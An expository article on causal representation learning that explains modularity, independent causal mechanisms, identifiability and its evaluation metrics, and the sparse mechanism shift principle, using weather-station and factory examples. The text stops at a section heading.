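# Causal modularity and the minimal-change principle in causal representation learning

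## What are causal mechanisms, latent variables and identifiability?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover, from raw data such as images, the variables that caused the data and the causal relations among those variables. Most work on causality takes the variables as given. For example, a table might have one column for smoking and another for lung cancer, and the task is to find out how the two are related. By contrast, the pixels of a photograph record the joint effect of objects, their positions and the lighting, so an algorithm has to work out what the causes were as well as how they affect one another. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) called this a central problem for both artificial intelligence and the study of causality.

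Much of the work in causal representation learning relies on two assumptions. Modularity is the assumption that one causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same. The minimal-change principle is the assumption that data from different settings differ because only a few mechanisms change, or because mechanisms change only in restricted ways. Stating either assumption exactly requires some technical terms.

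### Structural causal models

The usual formal description of a causal system is the structural causal model. It lists variables Z₁, …, Zₙ and gives each of them an assignment:

Zᵢ := fᵢ(Paᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Paᵢ (for "parents") stands for the direct causes of Zᵢ, fᵢ is a fixed function, and Uᵢ is a random noise term covering everything else that affects Zᵢ. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, not the reverse. The noise terms are independent of one another, since any dependence between them would need a cause that is missing from the list of variables. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives a graph, which the standard theory requires to have no cycles.

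The function and its noise together make up the mechanism of Zᵢ. Because the noise is random, one can also write the mechanism as a conditional distribution, P(Zᵢ | Paᵢ), which gives the probability of each value of Zᵢ given the values of its causes.

Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), in *Elements of Causal Inference*, illustrate this with the altitude A and average temperature T of places on a map. The two are correlated, and the arrow runs from A to T. Lifting a city up a mountain would make it colder, whereas a massive heating system around the city would leave its altitude alone. Probability theory by itself does not contain this asymmetry, because the joint distribution splits in two ways that are equally correct:

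P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T)

Only the first split follows the causal arrows. It is the causal factorisation, the product of each variable's distribution given its direct causes. For n variables, it is P(Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Z₁ | Pa₁) × … × P(Zₙ | Paₙ), where Paᵢ denotes the direct causes of Zᵢ and each factor corresponds to one mechanism.

The choice of factorisation starts to matter once there is a second dataset. Schölkopf and colleagues compare weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The spread of altitudes differs between the countries, so P(A) differs, but the physics that makes high places cold is the same, so P(T | A) should be nearly the same too. An invented example shows what happens to the non-causal factorisation, P(T)P(A | T). Let temperature in degrees Celsius be 15 − 6A + U, with A in kilometres and normally distributed noise U with a standard deviation of 3. In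 one country altitudes are normally distributed around 0.5 km, in another around 1.5 km, both with a standard deviation of 0.5 km. A station at 1 km then has an expected temperature of 9 degrees in either country. But the expected altitude of a station that records 9 degrees is 750 metres in the first country and 1,250 metres in the second. Changing P(A) alone changes both P(T) and P(A | T).

### Interventions and domains

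An intervention replaces one or more of the assignments. A hard intervention fixes a variable at a constant, which cuts it off from its causes. For example, a thermometer in a chamber held at 20 degrees no longer responds to altitude. In the factorisation, the constant replaces the factor for that variable and the other factors stay the same, which already assumes modularity. A soft intervention changes the mechanism without fixing the variable's value. For example, if the atmosphere changed so that temperature fell faster with altitude, temperature would still depend on altitude.

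Researchers also distinguish perfect from imperfect interventions, though not always consistently. Schölkopf and colleagues use "perfect" as a synonym for "hard". The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses it more broadly, for any intervention that removes the influence of the original causes, even if the variable still varies at random. There, an imperfect intervention changes the mechanism but keeps all the original causes. The difference matters because some theorems require the intervention to remove the arrows into a variable.

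A domain is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a style of image. Austria and Switzerland are two domains in the example above. Distribution shift is the difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is applied to. Schölkopf and colleagues attribute every such shift to a change in at least one mechanism, so moving between domains resembles an unplanned intervention with an unrecorded target. Data from several domains are therefore somewhere between observational and experimental data.

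### Latent variables and the mixing function

In the representation-learning setting nobody measures the Z's. They are latent variables, and the data X arise from them through a mixing function g:

X = g(Z)

For images, g is something like the rendering process that turns a scene into pixels. For example, pictures of a ball on a table under a lamp could have three latent variables: the ball's left-right position, its front-back position and the lamp's brightness. Every pixel depends on all three, so no pixel corresponds to just one of them.

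Most theorems require g to be smooth and invertible. Invertibility means that different states of the scene always produce different pictures, so a picture in principle determines the full state. A ball hidden behind a box violates this assumption. An image may have a million pixels but depend on only a handful of latent variables, in which case the possible images form a low-dimensional surface inside the space of all pixel patterns.

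The learner has the pictures and often a label for the domain each came from. It doesn't have Z or g, and usually doesn't have the graph over Z. It produces an encoder, normally a neural network, that maps each picture to a list of numbers Ẑ, the estimated latent variables. These estimates can be wrong even if the model fits the data well, because a model can reproduce the distribution of pictures perfectly from a scrambled set of latent variables.

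### Identifiability

Latent variables are identifiable if the data distributions and the stated assumptions together determine them up to specified ambiguities. This definition treats the distributions as fully known, which in effect requires unlimited data, so identifiability does not guarantee that a given algorithm will recover the variables from a finite sample.

Some ambiguity always remains, since no set of pictures can determine the order of the latent variables or the unit of brightness. Definitions of identifiability therefore specify a class of permitted transformations. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) defines identifiability using the map from the true latent variables Z to their estimates Ẑ, which applies the mixing function and then the encoder. If this map belongs to the permitted class, the encoder has identified the latent variables up to that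 class. A strict class allows only reordering and rescaling, while a looser one allows any invertible linear mixture plus a constant, so each estimate may blend all the true variables.

Component-wise identifiability allows the recovered variables to be in a different order and each to be transformed by its own invertible function. For example, an encoder for the ball pictures could return the cube of the brightness, the left-right position with its sign flipped, and the front-back position unchanged. This is allowed because each output depends on exactly one cause and keeps all the information about it.

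Block-wise identifiability is a weaker condition that requires recovering a group of variables only as a whole, up to an invertible function of the group. Suppose that the encoder returned the sum and the difference of the ball's two position coordinates. Neither number is a coordinate, but together they determine the position, and neither depends on brightness. The position block is therefore identified, although its individual coordinates are not. If either number also depended on brightness, the block would not be identified. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, applied this notion to a split that recurs throughout the field, between a "content" block that stays the same across two versions of an image and a "style" block that may change.

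How much identifiability is needed depends on the task, as *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with two cases. Recovering a group of confounders (common causes that distort the apparent effect of a treatment) as a block is enough to adjust for them, even if the individual confounders remain entangled. But even perfect component-wise recovery is not enough to estimate the average effect of a treatment on a latent outcome, because the outcome is recovered only up to an unknown invertible function, which can change the scale on which the effect is measured.

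### Two scores, and what they can hide

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and R-squared (R²) are two common measures of how closely an encoder recovers the true latent variables in experiments. Both require knowing those variables, so their use is largely restricted to simulations and specially built datasets. Joshi and colleagues searched major machine-learning venues from 2020 to 2025 and found 62 papers on causal representation learning and a neighbouring field, nonlinear independent component analysis. MCC was the main score in 25 of them and R² in nine. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) still uses both.

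To compute the MCC, one takes the correlation between every true latent variable and every estimated one, ignores the signs, pairs each true variable with a different estimate so that the total is as large as possible, and averages over the pairs:

MCC = (1/d) × the largest achievable sum of |corr(Zᵢ, Ẑ_π(i))|

where d is the number of latent variables and π is the pairing. The score runs from 0 to 1 and serves as a measure of component-wise recovery. It comes in two versions. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation detects straight-line relations, so a normally distributed variable that the encoder returns as its cube scores only about 0.77, although nothing has been lost. Spearman correlation compares ranks and gives the same encoder a 1.

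R² is the share of the variance in the true variables that a regression on the estimated variables can explain. It suits block-wise recovery because the regression can combine several estimates to predict each true variable. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2022) uses MCC for the latent variables that change across domains and R² for the block that does not. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, uses MCC for component-wise recovery and R² for block-wise recovery.

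The main trouble with the MCC is that it rises when the latent variables are correlated with each other, and variables that cause one another usually are. Joshi and colleagues work this out for an encoder that blends two latent variables of equal variance, returning Z₁ + εZ₂ and εZ₁ + Z₂ with ε between 0 and 1. If the true variables have correlation ρ, each estimate correlates with its partner at

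(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ)

When ε is 0.5, the encoder blends the latent variables heavily and separates none of them. The same encoder still scores 0.89 when the latent variables are uncorrelated, which is already higher than one might expect, and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9.

The MCC can be misleadingly high in two other cases. If the average covers only the matched pairs, an encoder that returns just one factor out of ten still gets a perfect 1. Small samples also inflate the score, because the pairing selects the largest correlations. In Joshi and colleagues' simulations, random noise reached 0.83 when there were half as many output dimensions as samples. They advise distrusting the MCC when the ratio of output dimensions to samples exceeds about one tenth, and reporting what a random encoder would have scored.

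R² largely escapes the small-sample problem, but it cannot distinguish a clean set of variables from an invertible linear mixture of them. This is appropriate when the goal is to recover the variables only as a block. A more serious problem is that R² does not reliably detect leakage, where the encoder's output also depends on latent variables it was meant to exclude. Yao and colleagues argue that R² measures predictability, not identifiability. They trained an encoder to isolate one latent variable, Z₁, in a system where Z₁ is a cause of Z₂ and Z₃. The output predicted Z₁ almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998, but it also reached 0.75 on Z₂ and 0.80 on Z₃, because effects can be predicted from their causes. They then deliberately mixed some Z₂ and Z₃ into the output. R² on Z₁ stayed at 0.94, while the scores on Z₂ and Z₃ fell to 0.54 and 0.66, so the contaminated version looked more selective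 by this measure. They propose testing whether the output still depends on each true variable when the others are held fixed, and this test did distinguish the two versions.

Joshi and colleagues nevertheless recommend R² when latent variables are correlated. The two positions are compatible because the groups want to measure different things. Joshi and colleagues want a score that does not change when only the correlation changes, and R² meets this requirement if the encoder has kept all the information. Yao and colleagues want to know whether an output contains one variable and nothing else, which R² was not designed to detect. A high R² is decent evidence that an output retains most of a block, but poor evidence that it contains nothing else.

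### Why assumptions about change are wanted

Latent variables, even independent ones, cannot be identified from a single data distribution if the mixing function is nonlinear and unrestricted and no further assumptions are made. This result dates from 1999, and von Kügelgen and colleagues and most later authors build on it. Identification fails because many different sets of latent variables, each with its own mixing function, produce exactly the same observed data. Data from several domains rule out some of these sets, since one mixing function then has to account for several distributions at once. But if anything could differ between domains, a new domain would carry little information about the old ones. Researchers therefore add assumptions about which mechanisms may change, how many, and in what way.

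## What does it mean for causal mechanisms to be modular?

Researchers use "modularity", "autonomy" and "independent mechanisms" for at least four different claims. Suppose that a company runs many factories, each with one machine that cuts rods and another that bends them. The cutter determines the distribution of rod lengths, P(X), and the bender determines the angle of the bend given the length, P(Y | X). Someone who calls these two mechanisms modular might mean any of the following:

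- Separate alterability: there is some way to change the cutter without changing the bender. This fails if a single dial controls both machines.
- Invariance: when someone makes a certain kind of change to the cutter, the bender still treats a rod of a given length as it did before. This fails if the machines share a weak power supply, so that running the cutter faster slows the bender.
- Independent change: across factories, the way the cutter works is statistically independent of the way the bender works. This fails if head office always sends out new settings for both machines together.
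- No shared information: a full description of the cutter does not help anyone to describe the bender. This fails if one engineer built the same unusual motor into both.

Modularity as defined earlier combines separate alterability with invariance.

### Which claims imply which

The cutter is separately alterable if there is at least one way to change it alone, whereas invariance requires every change of the stated kind to leave the other mechanisms unchanged. With the weak power supply, speed adjustments violate invariance, but an engineer could still alter the cutter alone by fitting a different blade. Invariance implies separate alterability only if some change of the stated kind is possible, because a sealed cutter that nobody can adjust satisfies invariance trivially.

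Even together, these two claims do not imply the others. Head office can change both machines at once even though each has its own dial and neither affects the other. Two machines with the same unusual motor contain information about each other even if adjusting one never disturbs the other.

Independent change is some evidence for invariance, because if faster cutters slowed the benders, cutter and bender speeds would normally be correlated across factories. But this evidence only covers changes that have happened. If every factory has always run its cutter slowly, nobody will have found out that the power supply is too weak to run the cutter faster without slowing the bender.

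Mechanisms can share no information in one domain but much across many. Suppose that the power supply delivers a fixed total of c watts, so that when the cutter draws a watts, the bender gets b = c − a. In a single factory with an arbitrary c, knowing a or b doesn't help to describe the other. Yet raising a by 10 lowers b by 10, so invariance fails. If 100 factories have the same c, we can work out every b from c and the list of a's, so the list of a's and the list of b's share a great deal of information.

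Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, give a general version of this link. Suppose pairs of values are drawn independently of one another, and the first and second values are put in separate lists. As the lists grow, the information they share per entry approaches the statistical dependence between the paired values. So if the histories of two mechanisms across many domains share no information, the mechanisms also change independently. Mechanisms that change independently can still share information, however. For example, factories can adjust their cutters and benders independently even if all the machines contain the same motor.

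### From economics to independent causal mechanisms

The idea of modularity comes from economics. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) asked why relations that fit economic data well so often fail on new data, and used a car as an example. On a flat, dry road, one can measure very accurately how the car's top speed depends on the position of the gas pedal. This relation is enough to drive at a chosen speed, but it may fail if any working part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little autonomy, a term borrowed from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. The laws of thermodynamics and friction are highly autonomous by comparison, because they describe how some parts of the car work regardless of what happens in the others.

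In the formal version, one equation in a system changes and the rest stay the same. For example, let demand for a good be q = r − p, where q is quantity, r is income and p is price, and let supply be q = 2p. Solving the two equations gives p = r/3 and q = 2r/3, and these relations would fit the data perfectly. If a new technology or tax then changes supply to q = p, the solutions become p = r/2 and q = r/2. The two earlier relations no longer hold, although the demand equation has not changed. Haavelmo called derived relations like these "confluent" and pointed out that they are never more autonomous than the equations they come from.

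Haavelmo treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A relation is more autonomous if it would hold under a larger share of the structures the economy might conceivably have. He distinguished autonomy from persistence in actual data, since a fragile relation can last for decades if nothing disturbs it. Similarly, in causal representation learning, a relation may hold in every training domain only because of which domains were chosen.

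Later economists used the word "autonomous" in more than one way. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one participant contrasted Frisch's sense, in which a feature stays the same when other things change, with that of Tjalling Koopmans, who called a relation autonomous if it could be moved from one model to another. Schölkopf and colleagues also trace the idea to Herbert Simon's invariance criterion, which says that the true causal order is the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention. Here invariance is a test of causal direction as well as a desirable property of an equation.

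The modern definition of an intervention has the same origin. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) starts from a 1943 paper in which Haavelmo imagined a government that adjusts its spending to keep national income fixed. Haavelmo changed only the equation for income and kept those for consumption and private investment. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed deleting the equation for the controlled variable, and in the 1990s Pearl and others translated this into deleting the arrows that point into the variable.

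A well-known objection is that a policy can change the equations economists use to predict its effects. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that this was why the large economic models of the time had failed. Pearl replies that the description of an intervention should include such side effects, so if a policy changes two mechanisms, one should ask for the effect of changing both. This reply works, but it makes invariance close to true by definition, because any change that disturbs a second mechanism now counts as an intervention on two. The factual question is then whether anyone can change one mechanism without changing others, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that this is possible in many real systems.

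Schölkopf and colleagues combine these ideas in the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which the process generating a system's variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Mechanisms do not influence each other if changing one does not change any other, which requires that separate interventions be possible. This part of the principle therefore covers separate alterability and invariance. Schölkopf and colleagues also connect it to the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, according to which small changes in distribution usually affect only some of the mechanisms. Mechanisms do not inform each other if knowing some of them reveals nothing about another.

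The two halves are easy to confuse. Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, defines "autonomy, also called modularity" as the full principle, including the information half, but the interventions that follow need only the influence half. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define autonomy more narrowly, as replacing one equation while keeping the others, and list independent noise terms as a separate, optional assumption. Schölkopf and colleagues instead treat independent noise as a special case of their principle. The difference matters when there is a hidden common cause. Suppose a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. The noise terms for smoking and cancer are then dependent, but a smoking ban can still leave the mechanism for cancer unchanged.

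*Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) argues that the claim that changing one mechanism leaves others unchanged should be a separate principle from the claim that knowing one mechanism gives no information about others. In the paper's example, a person enters a dim, unfamiliar room and finds a push button instead of the expected toggle switch. People readily guess that the button turns on the light, because similar objects tend to have similar effects. Their knowledge of toggle switches informs them about the button, even though rewiring the button would not affect toggle switches elsewhere.

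Time series are an even clearer case. If the same rule produces each day's value from the previous day's, then the mechanisms for Tuesday and Wednesday are identical, and Janzing and Schölkopf acknowledge that independence in the information sense "fails spectacularly". An experimenter could still override Tuesday's value without changing Wednesday's rule.

### Measuring what two mechanisms share

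Saying that one mechanism carries no information about another is difficult to make precise with ordinary statistics. Within a single domain each mechanism occurs only once, so there is nothing to correlate. Janzing and Schölkopf therefore turned to algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in individual objects. Their definition takes four steps:

1. Write each mechanism as a string of bits, for instance as a program that computes its probabilities.
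2. Measure the information in a string s by its Kolmogorov complexity K(s), the length of the shortest program that prints s and then stops. A million zeros have a very low complexity, while a million coin flips almost always need about a million bits.
3. Compare compressing two strings separately with compressing them together. The saving is their algorithmic mutual information, I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y), up to a constant that does not depend on the strings.
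4. Call the mechanisms independent if joint compression saves essentially nothing.

For a whole causal model, this means that the shortest description of the joint distribution is just the shortest descriptions of the mechanisms, one after another:

K(P(Z₁, …, Zₙ)) = K(P(Z₁ | Pa₁)) + … + K(P(Zₙ | Paₙ))

again up to a constant. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) offers an intuition for what counts as dependence: if two mechanisms are closely related, one can imitate the second by applying the first and then making a simple correction. For example, rotating an image by 31 degrees is the same as rotating it by 30 degrees and then by one more.

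Two objects can be very similar and still share little information. Janzing and Schölkopf imagine two people who each write down the same 1,000 bits, which turn out to be the binary digits of π. The match doesn't show that they communicated, because each could have produced the digits independently. A short program can print these digits, so each string contains little information, and the two strings can share only a little.

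Their main example shows how the definition separates cause from effect. Let X be a fair coin flip with values −1 and 1, and let Y = μ + λX plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The distribution of Y then has two humps, centred on μ − λ and μ + λ. In the causal direction, P(X) has no free parameters and P(Y | X) needs μ, λ and σ, so the two mechanisms have nothing in common. In the other direction P(Y) needs all three parameters, and the conditional distribution is an S-shaped curve:

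P(X = 1 | Y = y) = ½ [1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)]

P(Y) already determines μ and λ/σ², the numbers needed to describe this curve, so describing the factors together takes three numbers instead of the five needed to describe them separately.

The overlap would be a strange coincidence if Y caused X. With μ = 5 and λ = 2, the humps are centred on 3 and 7, and the curve crosses one half at 5. Nothing about a mechanism that turns Y into X would explain why it switches exactly halfway between the humps of its input. Janzing and Schölkopf reject Y → X for this reason, without needing to compare it with X → Y. If the curve had its own unrelated parameters, Y → X would be plausible again, but the joint distribution would no longer consist of two normal distributions.

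*Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) points out that algorithmic information is symmetric, meaning that describing x and then y given x takes as many bits as describing y and then x given y. Telling apart two graphs that imply the same conditional independences therefore requires the further postulate that mechanisms are independent in the true causal direction.

### Why nobody can compute it, and what people use instead

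No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every string. Finding the shortest program that prints s would require running all the shorter programs to see what they print. Some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify which ones, so we can't always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually print s.

*Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) describes two substitutes. The first is lossless compression, as in a zip file, which gives an upper limit on the complexity. The second is the minimum description length principle, which fixes a class of models and counts the bits needed to describe a model plus the bits needed to describe the data given that model. One then prefers the causal direction with the smaller total.

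Both substitutes depend on someone's choice of compressor or model class, and either can miss a regularity that two mechanisms share. The shared information is a difference between complexities, so upper bounds on the individual terms do not bound it. Janzing and Schölkopf admit that replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable measure of simplicity leaves the connection to their theory "rather vague". They also note a problem with the definition itself, which is that a coin's bias may be a number that no program can compute, so probabilities have to be described to some chosen accuracy.

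A statistical version avoids some of these difficulties. Lange and Kording describe the information half as the assumption that mechanisms are independent draws from a pool of possible mechanisms. With only one domain, this assumption is a prior belief, but with many domains it can be tested, because the mechanisms should vary independently across domains. The statistical version is therefore more useful for learning from several domains than the algorithmic definition, which is better understood as an ideal that practical methods imitate.

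### Independent mechanisms do not mean independent variables

Variables can be strongly dependent even if their mechanisms are independent. In the earlier weather station example, altitude and temperature have a correlation of about −0.71 within each country, but we can't learn anything about the physics that makes high places cold from the spread of station altitudes. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) represents this by adding each mechanism to the graph as a node with no causes. The mechanism nodes are independent of one another, while the ordinary variables are dependent because of the arrows between them.

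Statistically independent variables can also have the same mechanism. For example, if two coins from the same faulty mould each land heads with probability 0.6137, their mechanisms are the same, but their flips are still independent.

An algorithm that forces its latent variables to be statistically independent does not implement the principle of independent causal mechanisms. If the true latent variables cause one another, as altitude causes temperature, the algorithm imposes a condition that those variables violate.

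### Reasons to expect independence

The best argument for the principle concerns systems whose parts have separate origins. Schölkopf and colleagues' first example is vision, where people assume that an object and the position from which they see it are unrelated. Vision researchers call this the generic viewpoint assumption. A wire cube looks like a flat hexagon when seen exactly along its diagonal, but very few viewpoints produce this effect, so someone who sees a flat hexagon is usually right to infer a flat object. Optical illusions can rely on the exceptions. People also benefit from being able to change one part without influencing the others. Walking around an object changes the viewpoint but not the object or the lighting, which allows people to work out the object's three-dimensional shape even with one eye.

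The other main argument is that the same physical laws apply in different places and to different starting conditions, so a model that represents them as separate modules can reuse them. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that such a model should need to adapt only a few modules for a new task, and need fewer examples to do so.

These arguments are weaker for things that people have designed or that evolved together, since their parts often share a history and fit one another. Janzing and Schölkopf respond that if two mechanisms follow the same complicated rule, they infer a further causal link, such as a common designer. This is reasonable, but it makes the principle hard to refute, because one can treat any violation as evidence of something missing from the model. They describe the independence of mechanisms as a first principle, and say that deriving it from their other assumptions would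 be circular.

They also make dependence relative to background knowledge. The genomes of two unrelated people share a vast amount of information because both are human. Only similarity beyond what all humans share suggests a family relationship. Likewise, a push button and a toggle switch may share little information once one knows that both are light switches. A system that has to learn this from scratch would do better to assume that similar objects work in similar ways than to treat every mechanism as unrelated.

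None of the four claims limits how many mechanisms differ between two domains. A company could replace both machines in every factory, choosing each new machine independently, without violating any of the claims. Limiting the amount of change requires a further assumption.

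## What does the minimal-change principle add, and how is change counted?

The minimal-change principle limits how much domains can differ, which modularity does not. Its best-known version is the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. According to Schölkopf and colleagues, small changes in distribution "tend to manifest themselves in a sparse or local way" in the causal factorisation, so they should usually not affect all the factors at once. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) repeats this wording but calls it a principle instead of a hypothesis. The words "small", "tend" and "usually" make the claim hard to refute, and a theorem needs something more definite. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, write d for the number of mechanisms and Iᵉ for the set of mechanisms that differ from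 a shared baseline in domain e. They then require

0 < |Iᵉ| < d

"Sparse" change here means only that at least one mechanism must change and at least one must stay the same, so in a system of 100 mechanisms, 99 may change. In the probabilistic version, each mechanism has its own probability of differing between two domains, and that probability only has to stay away from 0 and 1.

Kun Zhang's research group uses a wider principle. Zhang's lecture slides, *Causal Representation Learning*, list "minimal (and independent) changes" among the footprints of causality in data. Kong and colleagues, from the same group, limit both how many latent variables change across domains and how they change. Each changing variable goes through a monotonic function, which stretches or shifts its values without scrambling their order. In their example, each domain contains the digits 0 to 9 at a particular angle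 of rotation. If the domain's influence on the pictures is unrestricted, a model may match the 1s in one domain with the 9s in another.

Minimal change can be a claim about the world or a rule for choosing between models. Zhang's slides use it as a rule when training an image generator. The generator has to match the pictures in every domain, while a penalty keeps the number of domain-specific dimensions small. Without the penalty, pairs of female and male faces that should have differed only in sex also differed in other ways, such as added sunglasses. The rule always yields a model, even when the domains differ in many ways, so a model with few domain-specific dimensions is not evidence that little changes between domains in the world.

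### Independent changes need not be few

Independent causal mechanisms do not guarantee sparse mechanism shift, because the number of changes also depends on how often each mechanism changes. Schölkopf and colleagues present sparse mechanism shift as a consequence of independence, which is too strong. Suppose that a system has ten mechanisms, and that each differs between two domains with probability 0.1, independently of the rest. The chance that at most two differ is then 93%. If the probability is 0.8, the mechanisms are just as modular, but eight differ on average, and the chance that at most two differ is less than one in 10,000.

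Low rates of change do not guarantee sparsity either. If one decision alters all ten mechanisms together in a tenth of cases, each mechanism changes with probability 0.1, but whenever one changes, all ten do.

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (Reizinger, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that distinguishes independence from sparsity. Each domain has a parameter θ for the distribution of the cause and a parameter ψ for the mechanism that produces the effect. Independence means that θ carries no information about ψ. Sparsity means that some but not all mechanisms change across domains, so in this two-mechanism model exactly one of the parameters changes and the other stays the same.

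The case for sparsity therefore needs a reason to expect low rates. In *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019) argue that agents can rarely influence many causal variables at a time. This is plausible when two domains differ by a single action, such as switching on a lamp, but less so for two countries or two hospitals, which may have been diverging for decades. Perry and colleagues call sparse mechanism shift a hypothesis and say that it is not easy to verify.

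### One changed number or three

The weather station example shows why the causal factorisation is the natural place to look for sparsity. Let each station be either high or low, and either cold or not cold. In both domains, 90% of high stations and 20% of low stations are cold. The only difference is that 20% of stations are high in the first domain and 50% in the second. The share of cold stations is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 in the first domain and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 in the second. Bayes' rule gives the remaining numbers:

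| Factorisation | Probability | First domain | Second domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | High | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Causal | Cold, given high | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Causal | Cold, given low | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Reverse | Cold | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Reverse | High, given cold | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Reverse | High, given not cold | 0.03 | 0.11 |

One number changes in the causal factorisation, compared with all three in the reverse one. Bengio and colleagues give the general count for a cause and an effect with N possible values each. If only the distribution of the cause changes, the causal model has to re-estimate N − 1 numbers and the reverse model N² − 1. For N = 10, these counts are 9 and 99. If the mechanism of the effect changes instead, the causal model has to re-estimate up to 90 numbers, so its advantage nearly disappears.

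Perry and colleagues prove that when one variable causes another, changing either causal mechanism changes both factors of the reverse factorisation. The proof assumes faithfulness, which rules out exact cancellations, but these are easy to construct. Suppose 20% of stations are high, and the share of those that are cold falls from 0.9 to 0.7 while the share of low stations that are cold rises from 0.2 to 0.25. The mechanism for temperature has changed, but the overall share of cold stations, which is one factor of the reverse factorisation, is still 0.34.

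A change to only one number in the reverse factorisation would also require a coincidence. For P(cold) to rise from 0.34 to 0.55 with the other two reverse numbers unchanged, P(high) would have to rise from 0.20 to 0.30, P(cold | high) from 0.90 to 0.96 and P(cold | low) from 0.20 to 0.37, all together. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) calls such a match contrived tuning. In its example, a child chooses a starting position X and a light barrier measures the resulting speed Y. Someone could replace the child or move the light barrier, but the two actions are unlikely to combine to change P(Y) while leaving P(X | Y) the same.

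### Five measures of change

Researchers use at least five measures of how much two domains differ:

- Mechanisms altered. *Causal Discovery from Changes* (2013) defines a mechanism change as giving new parameter values to one variable's mechanism while keeping its direct causes and all the other mechanisms.
- Coordinates moved. This is the number of latent variables whose own distribution differs between domains.
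- Dimension. This is how many numbers it takes to specify where a domain lies within the range of possible domains.
- Form. A model may restrict the kind of change instead of the amount, for example by allowing only monotonic functions, or only changes in the noise.
- Size. This is how far apart the distributions or their parameters are.

These measures can disagree. Suppose that altitude affects temperature and temperature affects snow depth, with no other arrows:

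| What differs between domains | Mechanisms altered | Coordinates moved | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average station altitude | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| How fast temperature falls with altitude | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average altitude, with a warmer climate that exactly offsets it | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Latitude, which affects all three mechanisms | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| The response of snow to temperature, in an arbitrary way | 1 | 1 | Unlimited |

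The first row is the most important case in practice. Altitude is a root cause (it has no causes within the model), and changing its mechanism moves every variable downstream. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) requires that changing one learned factor in a causal representation correspond to changing one causal factor, with effects that spread through the latent graph. Many coordinates of a correct representation can therefore change when only one mechanism does.

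Kong and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the latent variables are independent within each domain. With no arrows between the variables, each one's distribution is its mechanism, so the number of mechanisms that change equals the number of variables whose distributions change. This assumption suits their division of the latent variables into those that change across domains and those that don't, but it does not hold for variables that cause one another.

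Counting the wrong kind of change can make a method recover the wrong variables. Suppose that A and T in the earlier temperature formula, T = 15 − 6A + U, are the latent variables behind a set of pictures. If only A's mechanism changes, the distributions of both A and T change. But A and U together determine T, so a model can generate the same pictures from A and U, and then only A's distribution changes. A method that minimises the number of variables whose distributions change would choose this model and return the noise U instead of the temperature. Counting altered mechanisms would not favour the noise, because exactly one mechanism changes in each model.

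Size is also a poor guide to the number of altered mechanisms. A large change may affect only one mechanism, as when one variable is fixed at an extreme value, while a slight drift everywhere affects all of them. Some measures of size cannot distinguish the two factorisations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, is the average number of extra bits per observation needed to encode data from a new domain with a code designed for the old one. In the example with high and cold stations, it is 0.32 bits. In the causal factorisation, all of this comes from P(high). In the reverse factorisation, P(cold) contributes 0.13 bits and the two conditional probabilities contribute 0.15 and 0.04, giving the same total.

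Bengio and colleagues conjectured that the true causal model adapts to a new domain faster than other models because it has fewer mechanisms to adjust. In their simulations with N = 10, where only the cause's distribution changed, the causal model adapted faster, with the largest gap in the first 10 to 20 examples. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol and Bengio, 2020) found that this explanation was incomplete and that how far the parameters have to move is more relevant. The causal model has a large advantage when the cause's distribution changes, but the reverse model sometimes adapts faster when the effect's mechanism changes, so the conjecture does not hold in general.

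The number of changes researchers count also depends on how much data they have. Perry and colleagues point out that every mechanism may shift while only a few shift far enough for a statistical test to detect. Their method can still work, since it needs only the detectable changes to be sparse. But a larger sample from the same domains might reveal so many more changes that they no longer look sparse.

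### The count depends on the variables

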